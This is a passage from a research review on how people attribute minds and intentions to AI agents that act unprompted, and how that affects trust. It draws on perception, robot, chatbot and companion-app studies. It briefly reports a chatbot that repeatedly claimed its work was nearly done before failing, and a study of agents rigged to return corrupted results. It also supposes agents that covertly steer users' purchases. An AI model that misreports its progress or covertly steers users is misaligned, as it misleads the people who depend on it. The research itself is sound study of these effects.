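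An event trigger could make users see either more or less intention in the agent. Suppose a flight delay starts a run and the agent messages the user about the delay. A user who knows what started the run might think that a change in the airline's data set off a program, or that the agent noticed the delay and came to help. Naming the event might therefore strengthen the impression of a mind, while naming a timer is less likely to, since users have little reason to think an agent cares what time it is.

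The physically impossible collisions also suggest a risk. If people accept a visible contact as the cause of a movement it cannot explain, they might also accept a stated trigger as the cause of an action when the real trigger was something else.

### Pursuit and pace

People also infer intention from pursuit. In 2009, Gao, Newman and Scholl showed viewers displays of moving objects, some of which included a "wolf" chasing a "sheep", and asked them to find the chase. The experimenters varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from a direct line to the sheep. According to Parovel, viewers could not detect the chase when this maximum angle was greater than 30 degrees, even though the wolf was still doing a good deal of chasing. Even a wolf that is constantly 60 degrees off course closes in on a stationary sheep at half its full speed (the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5).

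Viewers also mistakenly see pursuit where there is none. Torabian and Grossman describe another set of displays in which arrows moved completely at random but always pointed at a target, and people saw the arrows as a pack hunting it.

These displays are the closest to the problem of judging an agent's goals, because the wolf has a real objective in the sense that a rule keeps bringing it nearer to the sheep. Viewers judged this objective by signs that usually accompany pursuit, such as a direct approach or a shape that faces its target, so they missed a real goal that lacked these signs and saw a goal where there were only signs. An agent that steered its user toward certain shops through a small bias in each recommendation would resemble a wolf that approaches indirectly, though this is only an analogy. Even for moving shapes, *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* describes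 the mechanisms as poorly understood.

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner proposed in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007) that people also see more of a mind in things that move at about human speed. They asked 240 people to rate 22 targets, including sloths, hummingbirds, sunflowers and rocks, for speed and for how much each appeared to have a mind. The more a target's speed differed from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three samples. In a second study, 63 students watched films of robots, animations and plastic figures at different speeds, and again saw the most mind in them at human speed.

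Slowing down a film also makes it longer and jerkier, so in the fourth study a purple blob moved down a city street at the same speed in every version, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle, and only the speed of the passersby varied. The 94 students rated the blob as having the most mind when its speed matched that of the people around it. The effect was weak, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings, and its statistical significance was borderline.

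Viewers in the third study rated people walking down a street, partly on competence and intelligence. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) later suggested that viewers may simply think better of people who move at an average speed. That explanation fits the walkers better than the blob, because viewers had less reason to think well of a blob that was eating a car.

An alert that arrives in the same second as a price change looks automatic, whereas one that follows half a minute of a "typing" indicator seems timed more like a person's message. Studies of robots and blobs give some reason to expect this timing to affect whether people see intention in software, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

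### Unpredictability and the need for an explanation

People also see minds in machines without watching how they move through space. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless when it responds predictably to its driver but may seem to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward as the driver brakes.

*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people see more of a mind in machines that behave unpredictably. People who said their computers malfunctioned more often credited them with more of a mind. Causation could run the other way here, since someone who treats a computer as a person may remember its failures better. In three experiments, participants attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets or robots than to predictable ones. Judging the unpredictable ones also produced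 more activity in brain regions involved in thinking about minds.

In one experiment, participants watched videos of a robot, and those who were offered money for predicting what it would do anthropomorphized it more than the others did. Wanting to predict a machine can therefore lead people to anthropomorphize it more, even when its behavior stays the same.

Seeing a machine in human terms also seems to satisfy people's wish to understand and predict it. Waytz and colleagues had participants write about a puppy, a robot, a mobile alarm clock and some animated shapes, describing two of them in human terms and two objectively. Participants felt that they understood the humanized ones better and could better predict what they would do. Waytz's 2013 account leaves open whether they could. If the feeling is false, a user who thinks of an agent as a considerate friend may be confident about what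 it will do next without having any better grounds.

People are less likely to see intention in things they control. In an experiment that Waytz recounts, participants who operated an electromagnet that moved a set of marbles rarely described the marbles as having intentions. Participants with no control over the magnet did so significantly more often. In other studies, people played money games with an unknown partner and were more likely to conclude that the partner was an intentional agent, not a mindless computer, when they lost or received an unfair share. People apparently look for explanations more for bad results than for good ones. Users may therefore see more intention in an AI agent that cancels the wrong subscription than in one that cancels the right one.

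Unpredictability and initiative are different properties. A news summary that arrives at eight every morning is self-initiated but predictable, while a chatbot that answers only when asked may still give bizarre replies. OpenClaw's heartbeat alerts are self-initiated and also unpredictable, because the user cannot tell when the next one will come. According to *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, unpredictability could make a machine seem more autonomous, which in turn encourages people to ascribe other human characteristics to it.

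### The three-factor theory

The experiments on unpredictable gadgets tested part of an earlier theory by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo. In *On seeing human* (2007), they proposed three causes to explain why people anthropomorphize on some occasions and not on others.

1. *Elicited agent knowledge* is what people know about humans, and how readily a thing brings that knowledge to mind. A human shape does this, and so do voice and gestures, according to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*.
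2. *Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict things well enough to deal with them. It should be strongest when a thing behaves unpredictably and when predicting it correctly matters.
3. *Sociality motivation* is the wish for company. People who lack human contact may look for it in animals, gadgets or gods.

Some of the evidence for the social factor comes from a study of Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get up and catch it. People who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire were more likely to attribute human traits to Clocky, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports that a direct replication with 178 participants found the same link between loneliness and anthropomorphism, and that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship reduced the tendency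 to anthropomorphize.

All three factors could be at work in the unprompted message about an internet bill. Its friendly wording resembles human speech, the user wants to know why it arrived, and a user who lives alone may be glad of the contact. Initiative matters mainly through the second factor, the need for an explanation. Its effect should therefore be larger when an agent can spend the user's money than when it sends jokes, because a user who wrongly predicts the agent's spending could lose money. Telling the user what triggered the message should weaken this second factor without changing the message's wording or the user's loneliness.

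The theory is less helpful for judging how much each factor contributes. It is compatible with the claim that initiative misleads users, based on effectance, and with the claim that the impression of intention comes almost entirely from language, based on elicited knowledge. Only measurements can decide between them.

### Whether people see intention or infer it

Researchers disagree about whether viewers of these films see life and intention directly, as they see color, or infer them from the movement. This affects whether correct information can remove the impression. People usually drop a mistaken conclusion when they learn the facts, but a visual illusion can persist. For example, two equal lines that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends still look unequal after people measure them.

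Parovel favors the view that people see intention rather than infer it. The impression is fast and hard to resist, appears very early in life, and persists in adults who know they are watching triangles. It also affects other visual processes, such as estimates of speed. Torabian and Grossman describe a study in which people watched only the movements of real pedestrians, filmed from the air. A computer model with no explicit representation of goals accurately predicted which scenes viewers would judge to be social interactions.

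Other results suggest a larger role for reasoning. A film like Heider and Simmel's has the same shapes and the same distances between them when played backward, but no sensible plot, and viewers judge the interactions differently. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports that a chase does not stand out immediately in a crowded display, as a visual feature might. Each added object slowed the search for a chase twice as much as the search for two objects of the same color. Schultz and Bülthoff found that doing a second task at the same time weakened the impression that their dot was alive but did not eliminate it.

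Parovel points out that ratings and free descriptions cannot separate what people see from what they conclude, since a viewer who calls a triangle "angry" may be seeing anger or inferring it. Researchers therefore turned to tasks that people can get wrong, such as finding a chase.

People may also recognize a goal in something without attributing a mind to it. Torabian and Grossman describe a type of experiment in which infants watch one shape get past a barrier to reach another. The barrier then disappears, and an observer who understands the shape's goal should expect it to go straight to the other shape. One influential theory holds that infants can reason this way, using only the goal and the obstacles, before they understand beliefs and desires.

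Most plausibly, a quick impression of life depends on movement, while a more specific idea of a thing's goal draws on attention, context and knowledge. People even infer goals they cannot see. Parovel notes that in some displays with a single self-propelled object and no target, viewers described the object as heading for something outside the picture.

### From moving shapes to messages

An email has no speed or heading, so it cannot trigger a visual process that responds to motion. The results on acceleration and chasing therefore do not apply directly to email. This also weakens the argument that users cannot help seeing a mind in an agent, because the evidence for that argument comes from motion. People may also find it hard not to see a mind behind fluent language, but that claim needs its own evidence.

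Timing does not transfer well to AI agents either. In Michotte's films of one square knocking another into motion, viewers no longer saw the first square as causing the second to move if the delay between contact and movement was longer than about 140 milliseconds. If a user schedules a summary in May and receives it in October, no perceptual process will link the request to the summary, and the user has to remember or work out the connection.

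The research on unpredictability is better evidence about software. According to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, participants in the 2010 research read descriptions of gadgets that worked predictably or unpredictably. They anthropomorphized the unpredictable gadgets more, even though they saw nothing move. The money games also support this, because the outcomes alone changed people's judgment of whether they were playing against a mind.

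The result on visible causes applies only partly to AI agents. Viewers of a dot on an empty background can see that nothing hit it, but someone who receives a notification cannot see what happened on the company's servers. This user is more like the newborn who watches an object come out from behind a screen and cannot see whether something set it moving. But a chat history that omits the prompts looks like a complete record in which nothing came before the agent's message. Hiding a trigger this way could make the agent's message seem more intentional than a plain notification does, but experiments with dots cannot confirm this.

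The effects may also be smaller in daily life. In the simplest displays, movement is almost the only information viewers have, so it can dominate their ratings. Someone who receives an agent's message also has its wording, the product's name and years of experience with automatic reminders. The viewers' ratings also had no consequences, whereas a user may have to decide whether to let an agent pay a bill.

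The marble experiment may be the closest parallel to an agent that runs on a schedule, because the same movements looked different to people who controlled them and people who did not. The person who writes the agent's schedule is like the participant who moved the marbles with a magnet. A spouse who shares the account but doesn't know about the schedule is like someone who saw only the marbles move, and might take a scheduled morning message for a thoughtful gesture.

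## Whether initiative makes robots and software seem to have minds

A dot that moves without being pushed looks more alive, and an AI agent that writes without being asked might seem more like a person for a similar reason. Testing this requires comparing an agent that acts unprompted with one that doesn't, while keeping everything else the same, including their wording. This is hard to do, and the results so far are mixed.

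### Reading about an assistant that starts itself

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, four experiments with 2,702 adults in the United States, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. All participants read a description of an invented assistant called Corion, which does calculations, looks things up and summarizes what it finds. The descriptions varied in whether Corion had autonomy (the capacity to govern itself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel).

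In Experiment 1, 254 people read one of two sets of seven statements about Corion, each followed by an example. One set described an autonomous Corion that could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of everyone else. When a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, it switched itself on, dropped its goal of doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. In the other set, Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. Everyone then read the same story about Corion's workday, in which a boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and rated from 0 to 100 how capable Corion was of things like having feelings and thinking analytically.

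People who had read the autonomous description rated Corion's mind about 28 points higher (*d* = 1.47, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group). Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. At 1.47, a person picked at random from the autonomy group would give a higher rating than a person picked at random from the other group roughly 85 percent of the time. Experiment 2 varied sentience instead. Its 256 new participants read that Corion felt either intense pleasure at the breeze or nothing, and mind ratings differed by about 45 points between the two versions (*d* = 2.14).

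Neither experiment told participants about both autonomy and sentience. Those who learned only that Corion could act on its own initiative had to guess whether it could also feel, and people in the autonomy group rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher than the others did (*d* = 1.30). Experiments 3 and 4, with 741 and 1,451 participants, gave everyone both kinds of information, in all four combinations. Experiment 4 also dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they called up ideas that readers already had.

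Autonomy still made Corion seem to have more of a mind, but the effect was smaller. Converted to the same measure, autonomy's effect on mind ratings was about 0.8 in Experiment 3 and 0.7 in Experiment 4, against about 2.5 and 2.0 for sentience. Autonomy's effect on Corion's apparent capacity to feel shrank from 1.30 to about 0.25. Much of the mind that people saw in the self-starting Corion of Experiment 1 was therefore probably a guess about what the description had left out. Users of real agents have to guess in the same way, since they can't tell from a message about an internet bill whether the agent that sent it can feel anything.

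Pauketat and colleagues also pooled 42 effects from the four experiments and found an average *d* of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages cover seven outcomes, including moral concern for AI and support for banning advanced systems, so they understate sentience's lead on mind perception. Autonomy made people feel more threatened than sentience did. It slightly raised the perceived harmfulness of AI in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three.

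The results are solid evidence about descriptions of autonomy, but turning itself on was only one item in the description of Corion. The text also said that Corion had inner goals, directed itself, was completely independent of others, and "decided" to change what it was doing. Readers who then report that Corion has a mind are, to some extent, just showing that they understood the text. In one of the pilot studies, people ranked free will, self-control and changing one's own goals near the core of autonomy, so the concept already includes much of what most people mean by a mind. No group in these experiments read a description as minimal as a fair one of OpenClaw's heartbeat would be, which is that it sends messages when a timer goes off, at times its user did not choose.

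Effects of this kind may not hold when people interact with an actual machine. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports two online experiments in which researchers' descriptions of a robot and the robot's social behavior each changed how much of a mind people saw in it. When the researchers combined both in a real-world experiment, the effects did not appear. They tentatively suggest that text and video show only part of an interaction, so one altered detail stands out more than it would in person. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

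### Robots that act first

In experiments with robots, people judge behavior instead of a description, and one of these experiments found nearly the opposite for mind perception. In *Relationship between social robot proactive behavior and the human perception* (2020), Tan, Zhao and colleagues tested five levels of proactive behavior in a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person operates the robot while participants think it is acting by itself. Every participant experienced all five levels and rated the robot's human attributes after each. Tan and colleagues report that the robot seemed warmer the more proactive it was, but people tended to attribute more of a mind to it when it showed no proactive behavior.

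The result on warmth also differs from earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues review, in which seeing an AI system as autonomous made people credit it with more competence and less warmth. The results may differ because the studies looked at different kinds of behavior. A household robot that approaches someone is usually offering them something, whereas Corion read about the wind for its own sake. People could easily see an agent as kind when it attends to them and cold when it acts independently of them.

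It is harder to explain why the passive robot seemed to have more of a mind. People may see an offer of service as part of a program, like an automatic door opening, but wonder what a robot intends when it holds back. This would fit the research on unpredictable gadgets, but Tan and colleagues' ratings cannot confirm it. Their result does rule out a simple rule that more initiative always makes an agent seem to have more of a mind. It also suggests that a user could find the message about the internet bill thoughtful without thinking the agent has any more of a mind than an ordinary chatbot.

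Warmth is also the more consistent result in two other studies. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) compared a robot whose behavior came from a motivation internal to its software with a robot that merely reacted. Participants rated the internally motivated robot as warmer and, to the researchers' surprise, as more animated and more humanlike. In a preliminary study a year earlier, the internally motivated robot also seemed warmer, but the reactive one seemed slightly more animated. Natural-looking movement can make a robot seem animated regardless of what triggers it, which may explain why the two studies differed on this rating.

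*Selfhood-attribution in a social context* (Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues, 2025) tested small wheeled robots that had neither speech nor a humanlike body. The robots were identical apart from a white triangle or square. In each of three experiments, 80 people watched films in which one robot displayed a social behavior and a control robot did not. The behaviors were turning toward another robot in passing, looking at the same object as that robot, and helping it when it was stuck.

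In the same group's earlier films, which showed robots on their own, signs such as learning or reaching the same goal by different routes consistently raised ratings of agency. Among the social behaviors, only helping raised them. Turning toward the other robot made no difference, with the data favoring "no effect" over "some effect" by about 19 to 1, and looking at the same object made no clear difference. Pohl and colleagues suspect that people see a trade-off between attending to others and pursuing one's own aims, so a sociable robot looks less like an agent with a goal. The results and discussion sections for their first experiment contradict each other about which robot scored higher on several other scales, but both report that agency did not differ.

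None of these three behaviors is initiative, since both robots in every pair drove around without any visible prompting. In the helping films, each robot set off on its own and pushed a cube, but only the helper's push freed the stuck robot, while the control's made no difference. Initiative was about equal, so the helper's higher agency rating must have come from how well its action fitted a goal. If software works the same way, an unprompted alert about a refund should make an agent seem more purposeful than an unprompted alert about something trivial, and a user's impression of the agent would depend more on how apt its messages were than on the fact that it sent them first.

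### Chatbots that choose when to speak

Group chats are useful for studying initiative in software because each participant has to decide when to join in. Earlier systems tried to predict from the transcript who would speak next. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, found that when a turn was open to anyone, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the right person 12.1 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. They then asked 24 people to review their own group chats and explain why they had spoken or held back, and built a chatbot based on their answers.

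The chatbot runs each time a new message arrives or ten seconds pass in silence. The software retrieves stored memories that resemble the latest message, giving less weight to those it has not used for a while, and the language model generates a few "thoughts" of under 15 words each. The model then evaluates each thought against eight considerations taken from the interviews, including whether it is relevant, whether it fills a gap in what people know, and whether others should have a turn. It must give reasons for speaking and for staying quiet before it rates the thought from 1 to 5.

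The software does not use that single rating. It takes the probability *p* that the model assigned to each possible rating, computes the average, and increases it by 2 percent for every step *n* since the chatbot last spoke:

score = (1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅) × 1.02ⁿ

The chatbot posts a thought if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the model gives a thought about someone's hiking trip a 30 percent chance of deserving a 3, a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 10 percent chance of a 5. The average is 0.9 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.8. The "active contributor" version of the chatbot has a threshold of 3.59, so it posts the thought at once. The "selective participant" version has a threshold of 4.09. If the rating stays the same, it holds the thought back for three more steps and posts it on the fourth, when the silence multiplier has raised the score to 4.11. People in the chat might think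 the chatbot had become more interested in the hike, even though its rating of the thought hadn't changed.

Liu and colleagues call the score "intrinsic motivation". They tested the method by simulating 100 conversations among four AI participants, half using the method and half using a model that predicted the next speaker. Ten people watched the conversations in pairs. They rated the thought-driven ones as more natural and humanlike and as showing more initiative, and preferred them 82 percent of the time. However, the chatbots in both sets joined in without being called on, and their messages differed in content as well as timing. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen contributions seem more human than badly chosen ones, but it provides little evidence about whether contributing unasked makes a chatbot seem more human. Liu and colleagues used simulation partly because people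 in their pilot studies struggled to notice when a chatbot's messages came and paid more attention to style and content. This is some support for the view that language matters more than initiative.

In a second study, six pairs of people chatted on Slack, a workplace messaging app, with three versions of the chatbot: the active contributor, the selective participant, and a "non-stop chatter" that often spoke even when no thought reached its threshold. Across all versions, the median rating for both human-likeness and initiative was 5 out of 7. The versions did not differ reliably in human-likeness, but the chatter gave a significantly stronger sense of social presence than the selective version and seemed more extroverted. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in human-likeness. It also had no purely reactive chatbot for comparison, since all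 three versions took some initiative.

The participants' comments are more revealing than the ratings. One participant said that the active contributor brought up new topics when the conversation was drying up, but also that its chatter was like that of an overeager language-exchange partner. Six of the 12 participants liked this version best. Seven liked the selective version least, and some thought it seemed uninterested or unmotivated. So the chatbot's silence also led people to attribute a mental state to it, in this case boredom. If users attribute a mind to a chatbot both when it speaks and when it doesn't, staying quiet will not necessarily make it seem more like a machine. Tan and colleagues' passive robot may have benefited from this tendency.

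### Companions that write first

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, studied agents that people keep as friends or partners. They read the public code of 12 projects, among them four companions and four assistants built on the same kind of timers and stored memory. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. They did not run the code, so their findings concern what the systems are set up to do.

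The companions and the assistants contact users for different reasons. An assistant called Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given the timing, the user's priorities and its earlier suggestions. Another, GAIA, acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks. The companions don't need a task to make contact. Miru can send a light greeting after a long silence or an unanswered message, and its prompt says that a long absence may signal coldness. N.E.K.O invites users to play small games. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat runs the model after a period of silence and sends its output to the user's phone, unless the model produces a marker for taking no action.

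Some companions also create material for such messages while the user is away. One called pulse has a timer that lets the model choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. Even when the model chooses rest, the software saves a short note about the interval and feeds it into later runs. The companion can then mention what it "did" that afternoon. An assistant running while the user is away typically tidies its records about the user, so the user may notice better answers but isn't told what the assistant did in the meantime.

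A user's refusal has different effects in different systems. If someone declines a game in N.E.K.O, the code makes the next invitation wait longer. In the assistant Leon, a model judges whether the reply was a refusal, and it could misread "maybe later". If it decides the user refused, the software makes similar suggestions less often. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat offers the user has turned down, but nothing enforces it. Miru writes the user's responses to earlier messages into its records of how the relationship is developing, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows these notes to the user. Turning down a message that says "thinking of you" may feel more like a snub than turning down a reminder.

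The interviewees were ten women aged 19 to 37, nine of whom described their agents as romantic partners. Several knew exactly what triggered an unprompted action and still saw a mind in the agent. One had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website, and she was very moved. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had set this off, she said that waking the agent "was programmed", but that the agent had decided at that moment what to do next. Another participant said she knew AI had no consciousness, but that her agent felt more like a being with a soul when it could express itself more.

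Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the setup leaves a choice to the model. This helps reconcile the interviews with the marble experiment, in which people who worked the magnet rarely saw intentions in the marbles. The magnet determined how the marbles moved, whereas the timer determines only when the model runs. If this is right, how much choice the model has matters more than whether it acts on its own initiative. A timer that sends a fixed reminder to take a pill should hardly suggest a mind to the person who set it, but the same timer attached to an open instruction might, even if that person wrote all the code.

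The interviews cannot establish whether initiative made the agents seem to have minds, because the agents also had latitude, memory and an affectionate manner. Feng and colleagues also recruited only people who already had a lasting relationship with an agent, which leaves out anyone who built the same timer and formed no such relationship. The influence may also partly run the other way, with people giving an agent more independence because they already see a mind in it. One participant said that she first came to see the AI model Claude as her partner and only then built a file in which it could record its desires. Another spent a long time connecting an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters.

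### An untested prediction

In *Perceived AGI*, Cochinescu (2026) makes the most direct argument that initiative itself makes software seem to have a mind. Cochinescu argues that unprompted action is hard to explain without supposing that its cause lies inside the agent, and predicts that people will attribute more of an inner life to a proactive agent than to an otherwise identical reactive one. The paper presents the claim as a hypothesis and reports no data from users. Cochinescu, a researcher at the University of Bucharest, also runs Anima Felix, a companion app that occasionally sends unprompted messages, and therefore has a commercial interest in what makes such software convincing.

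It also cites evidence against its own prediction. In a 2016 study of characters in a virtual world, Bogdanovych, Trescak and Simoff found that self-motivated action did not make the characters more believable. Cochinescu replies that watching a character in a scene is different from receiving messages over a long one-to-one relationship, but accepts that the prediction fails if the 2016 result also holds for such relationships. The two situations do differ, but the reply would be more persuasive if any of the experiments on conversation had compared an agent that writes first with one that only answers.

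The experiments with Corion, the wheeled robots and the Slack chatbot do not make that comparison. Tan and colleagues come closest by comparing a social robot that behaved proactively with one that did not. But a robot that approaches people also does more in front of them than one that waits, so some of the extra warmth may have come from what the robot did, regardless of who started the exchange.

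Cochinescu's planned experiment would use the same underlying model for both agents, cap the number of words per turn, and measure how relevant and how intrusive people find the messages. This would remove most of the obvious differences between the agents. But an unprompted message changes what the user writes next, so the two conversations would soon differ in other ways too, and any effect could only be attributed to the messages and replies together. Asking users for their judgment right after the first message would avoid this problem, but it would miss any impression that takes months of such messages to form.

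## Whether an agent that seems to have a mind is trusted more or less

If an agent's initiative makes it seem to have a mind, users might trust it more because it seems thoughtful, or less because it could have motives of its own. Researchers have found evidence for both, partly because they use the word "trust" for different things.

Under Lee and See's division, a user may trust the internet bill agent's competence (that it compared the prices correctly) or its purpose (that it picked the supplier that best suits the user). Sending the cancellation letter without reading it is reliance. Reliance is a behavior, so it can occur with either kind of trust, both, or neither.

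### A self-driving car called Iris

The best-known experiment suggesting that people trust an agent more when it seems to have a mind dates from 2014, when few people had ridden in a self-driving car. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley divided 100 people in a driving simulator into three groups. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice that gave much the same explanations.

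After about six minutes, participants rated their car. They then drove a second course, on which another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed the crash so that practically nobody could avoid it. They measured how much each participant's heart rate rose and had other people judge from video how startled the participant looked.

Participants credited Iris with more of a mind than the nameless self-driving car (*d* = 0.65). They also trusted it more on a measure that combined the questionnaire with reactions to the crash (*d* = 0.48). Questionnaire answers about feeling safe and being willing to give up control did not differ reliably between the two self-driving cars, but people in Iris stayed clearly calmer in the crash (*d* = 0.68).

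Waytz and colleagues concluded that a machine seems better at its job when it seems to have a mind. To measure mind, they asked people how smart the car, Iris, was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route. A good driver needs all of these abilities, so people who gave Iris a high score for mind were to some extent already rating its driving, which makes the finding less surprising.

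The prediction also covered only competence. The paper gives the example of a military robot built to kill, which should seem more lethal and more sinister if it appears able to think and plan. By the same logic, a user who suspects that the bill agent works for the rival supplier should find it more worrying if it seems to have more of a mind.

Staying calm in a crash is not the same as relying on the car. The experimenter suggested when to switch on the self-driving features, so the results don't show who would have handed over control without encouragement. They also don't isolate the effect of initiative. Iris spoke without being asked, at times the researchers had set, but in the other self-driving car the experimenter gave the same information, so the study compared a voice from the car with a voice from a person.

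Participants also blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the nameless car (*d* = 0.44). This was reasonable in the simulator, where the other driver was clearly at fault. The cause of an AI agent's bad result is often less clear, and a user who thinks of the agent as thoughtful might excuse its own mistakes and so trust it too much.

### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

Later experiments made a chatbot seem more human without making it seem more capable, and this did not raise trust overall. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. On a questionnaire, 75 percent rated the chatbot as conscious. But when participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human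 or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). Some people who say in such studies that a chatbot has a mind may therefore not have thought about the question until a researcher asked it.

The second experiment had 2,400 participants in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The least humanlike chatbot had a robot emoji and gave quick, factual replies in an even tone. The most humanlike one had a human emoji and a local first name, varied its speed, used slang, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but not more intelligent, competent or conscious.

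Participants then played a trust game with real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to give the chatbot. The most and least humanlike versions received almost the same amount (*d* = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out even an effect of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small. A trust game measures something closer to trust in purpose than trust in competence, because the player is betting on what the partner will choose to do with the points. However, it is an odd measure for a chatbot, which has no use for points.

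Participants sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot than to the least humanlike one (*d* = 0.25), perhaps partly because the most humanlike chatbot also wrote more. A company could therefore benefit from a humanlike design even if it didn't increase users' trust in the product.

The effects also differed by country, which the averages don't show. In Brazil, humanlike design increased users' reported trust and their tendency to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with the human name and slang but no added warmth reduced both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because each version had only about 100 users per country.

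Perceived competence may explain why a humanlike design raised trust in the car experiment but not in the chatbot experiment. Iris seemed smarter than the nameless car, but the humanlike chatbot seemed no smarter than the plain one. This explanation is only plausible, because a crash and a chat about food differ in many other ways. If it is right, an unprompted message should raise trust when it shows that the agent caught something the user had missed. A message that says only "thinking of you" would seem humanlike but should add little trust, at least in an assistant.

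### Relying on AI without trusting or checking it

People may keep relying on a system that has failed them. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other parts of her life.

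A medical student in the study received investment advice containing an invented figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who used chatbots every day, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up after a similar failure. Even so, these cases show that continued use is poor evidence of trust.

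Other users trust an agent without checking it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when an agent misleads them. They had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report or booking a trip, with agents set up to give corrupted results. Beforehand, 97 percent reported moderate to high trust in AI agents to do tasks correctly, and about 75 percent felt confident they could spot problems.

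Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20 percent when a reminder accompanied every reply and 25 percent when an alert interrupted the work. Only 2.7 percent correctly described what had gone wrong. Participants rated the corrupted medical report as the most serious case, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed a problem with it only 7.3 percent of the time.

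Participants who noticed something had started with slightly less trust in AI than the rest (3.68 versus 3.96 out of 5). Less trusting people may check more, or a trait such as caution may make people both less trusting and more likely to notice. Technical experts did no better than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's product and took the process for granted.

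All participants had assigned the tasks themselves, and no group used an agent that seemed to have less of a mind, so neither initiative nor mind perception can explain these rates. The study still suggests why initiative might matter. Li and colleagues argue that people are suspicious of an email from a stranger but inclined to trust an agent they have put to work. An unprompted message from a persistent agent resembles both, because nobody asked for it but it comes from a familiar helper. A user who treats it as the helper's work will probably check it as rarely as these participants did.

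### The puppet and its strings

In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, the management researchers Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam explain how seeming to have a mind could lower trust in an AI system as well as raise it. Their paper is theoretical, reports no experiment, and describes three effects of seeing agency in an AI system.

An agent that seems to have a mind also seems more capable, which raises trust. Users also pay more attention to whether the system itself is trustworthy and less to whether its designer is. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, a summary for general readers, compares the system to a puppet: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." But people expect to feel betrayed, not just annoyed, if something with agency lets them down, so they hold back some trust to avoid that feeling.

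Some invented numbers show how these effects could combine. Suppose a user rates the bill agent's trustworthiness 8 out of 10 and that of the company behind it 4. If the agent looks like a simple tool, the user might give the company three times as much weight as the agent, for an overall score of (8 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 5. If the agent seems to act for itself, the weights might reverse, for a score of (3 × 8 + 4) / 4 = 7, but fear of betrayal would then lower that score. A 1-point reduction would leave it at 6, so the user would trust this agent more than the simple tool. A 3-point reduction would leave it at 4, so the user would trust it less. The theory does not specify these amounts, so it cannot predict whether trust will rise or fall.

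It does reveal a risk that a total score would hide. A user who has stopped thinking about the operator is examining the wrong party, because any commission from the rival supplier would be in the operator's instructions. Shifting attention from the operator to the agent can also lower trust, for example in someone who has relied on a company for twenty years and knows nothing about its new agent.

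### Help that feels like criticism

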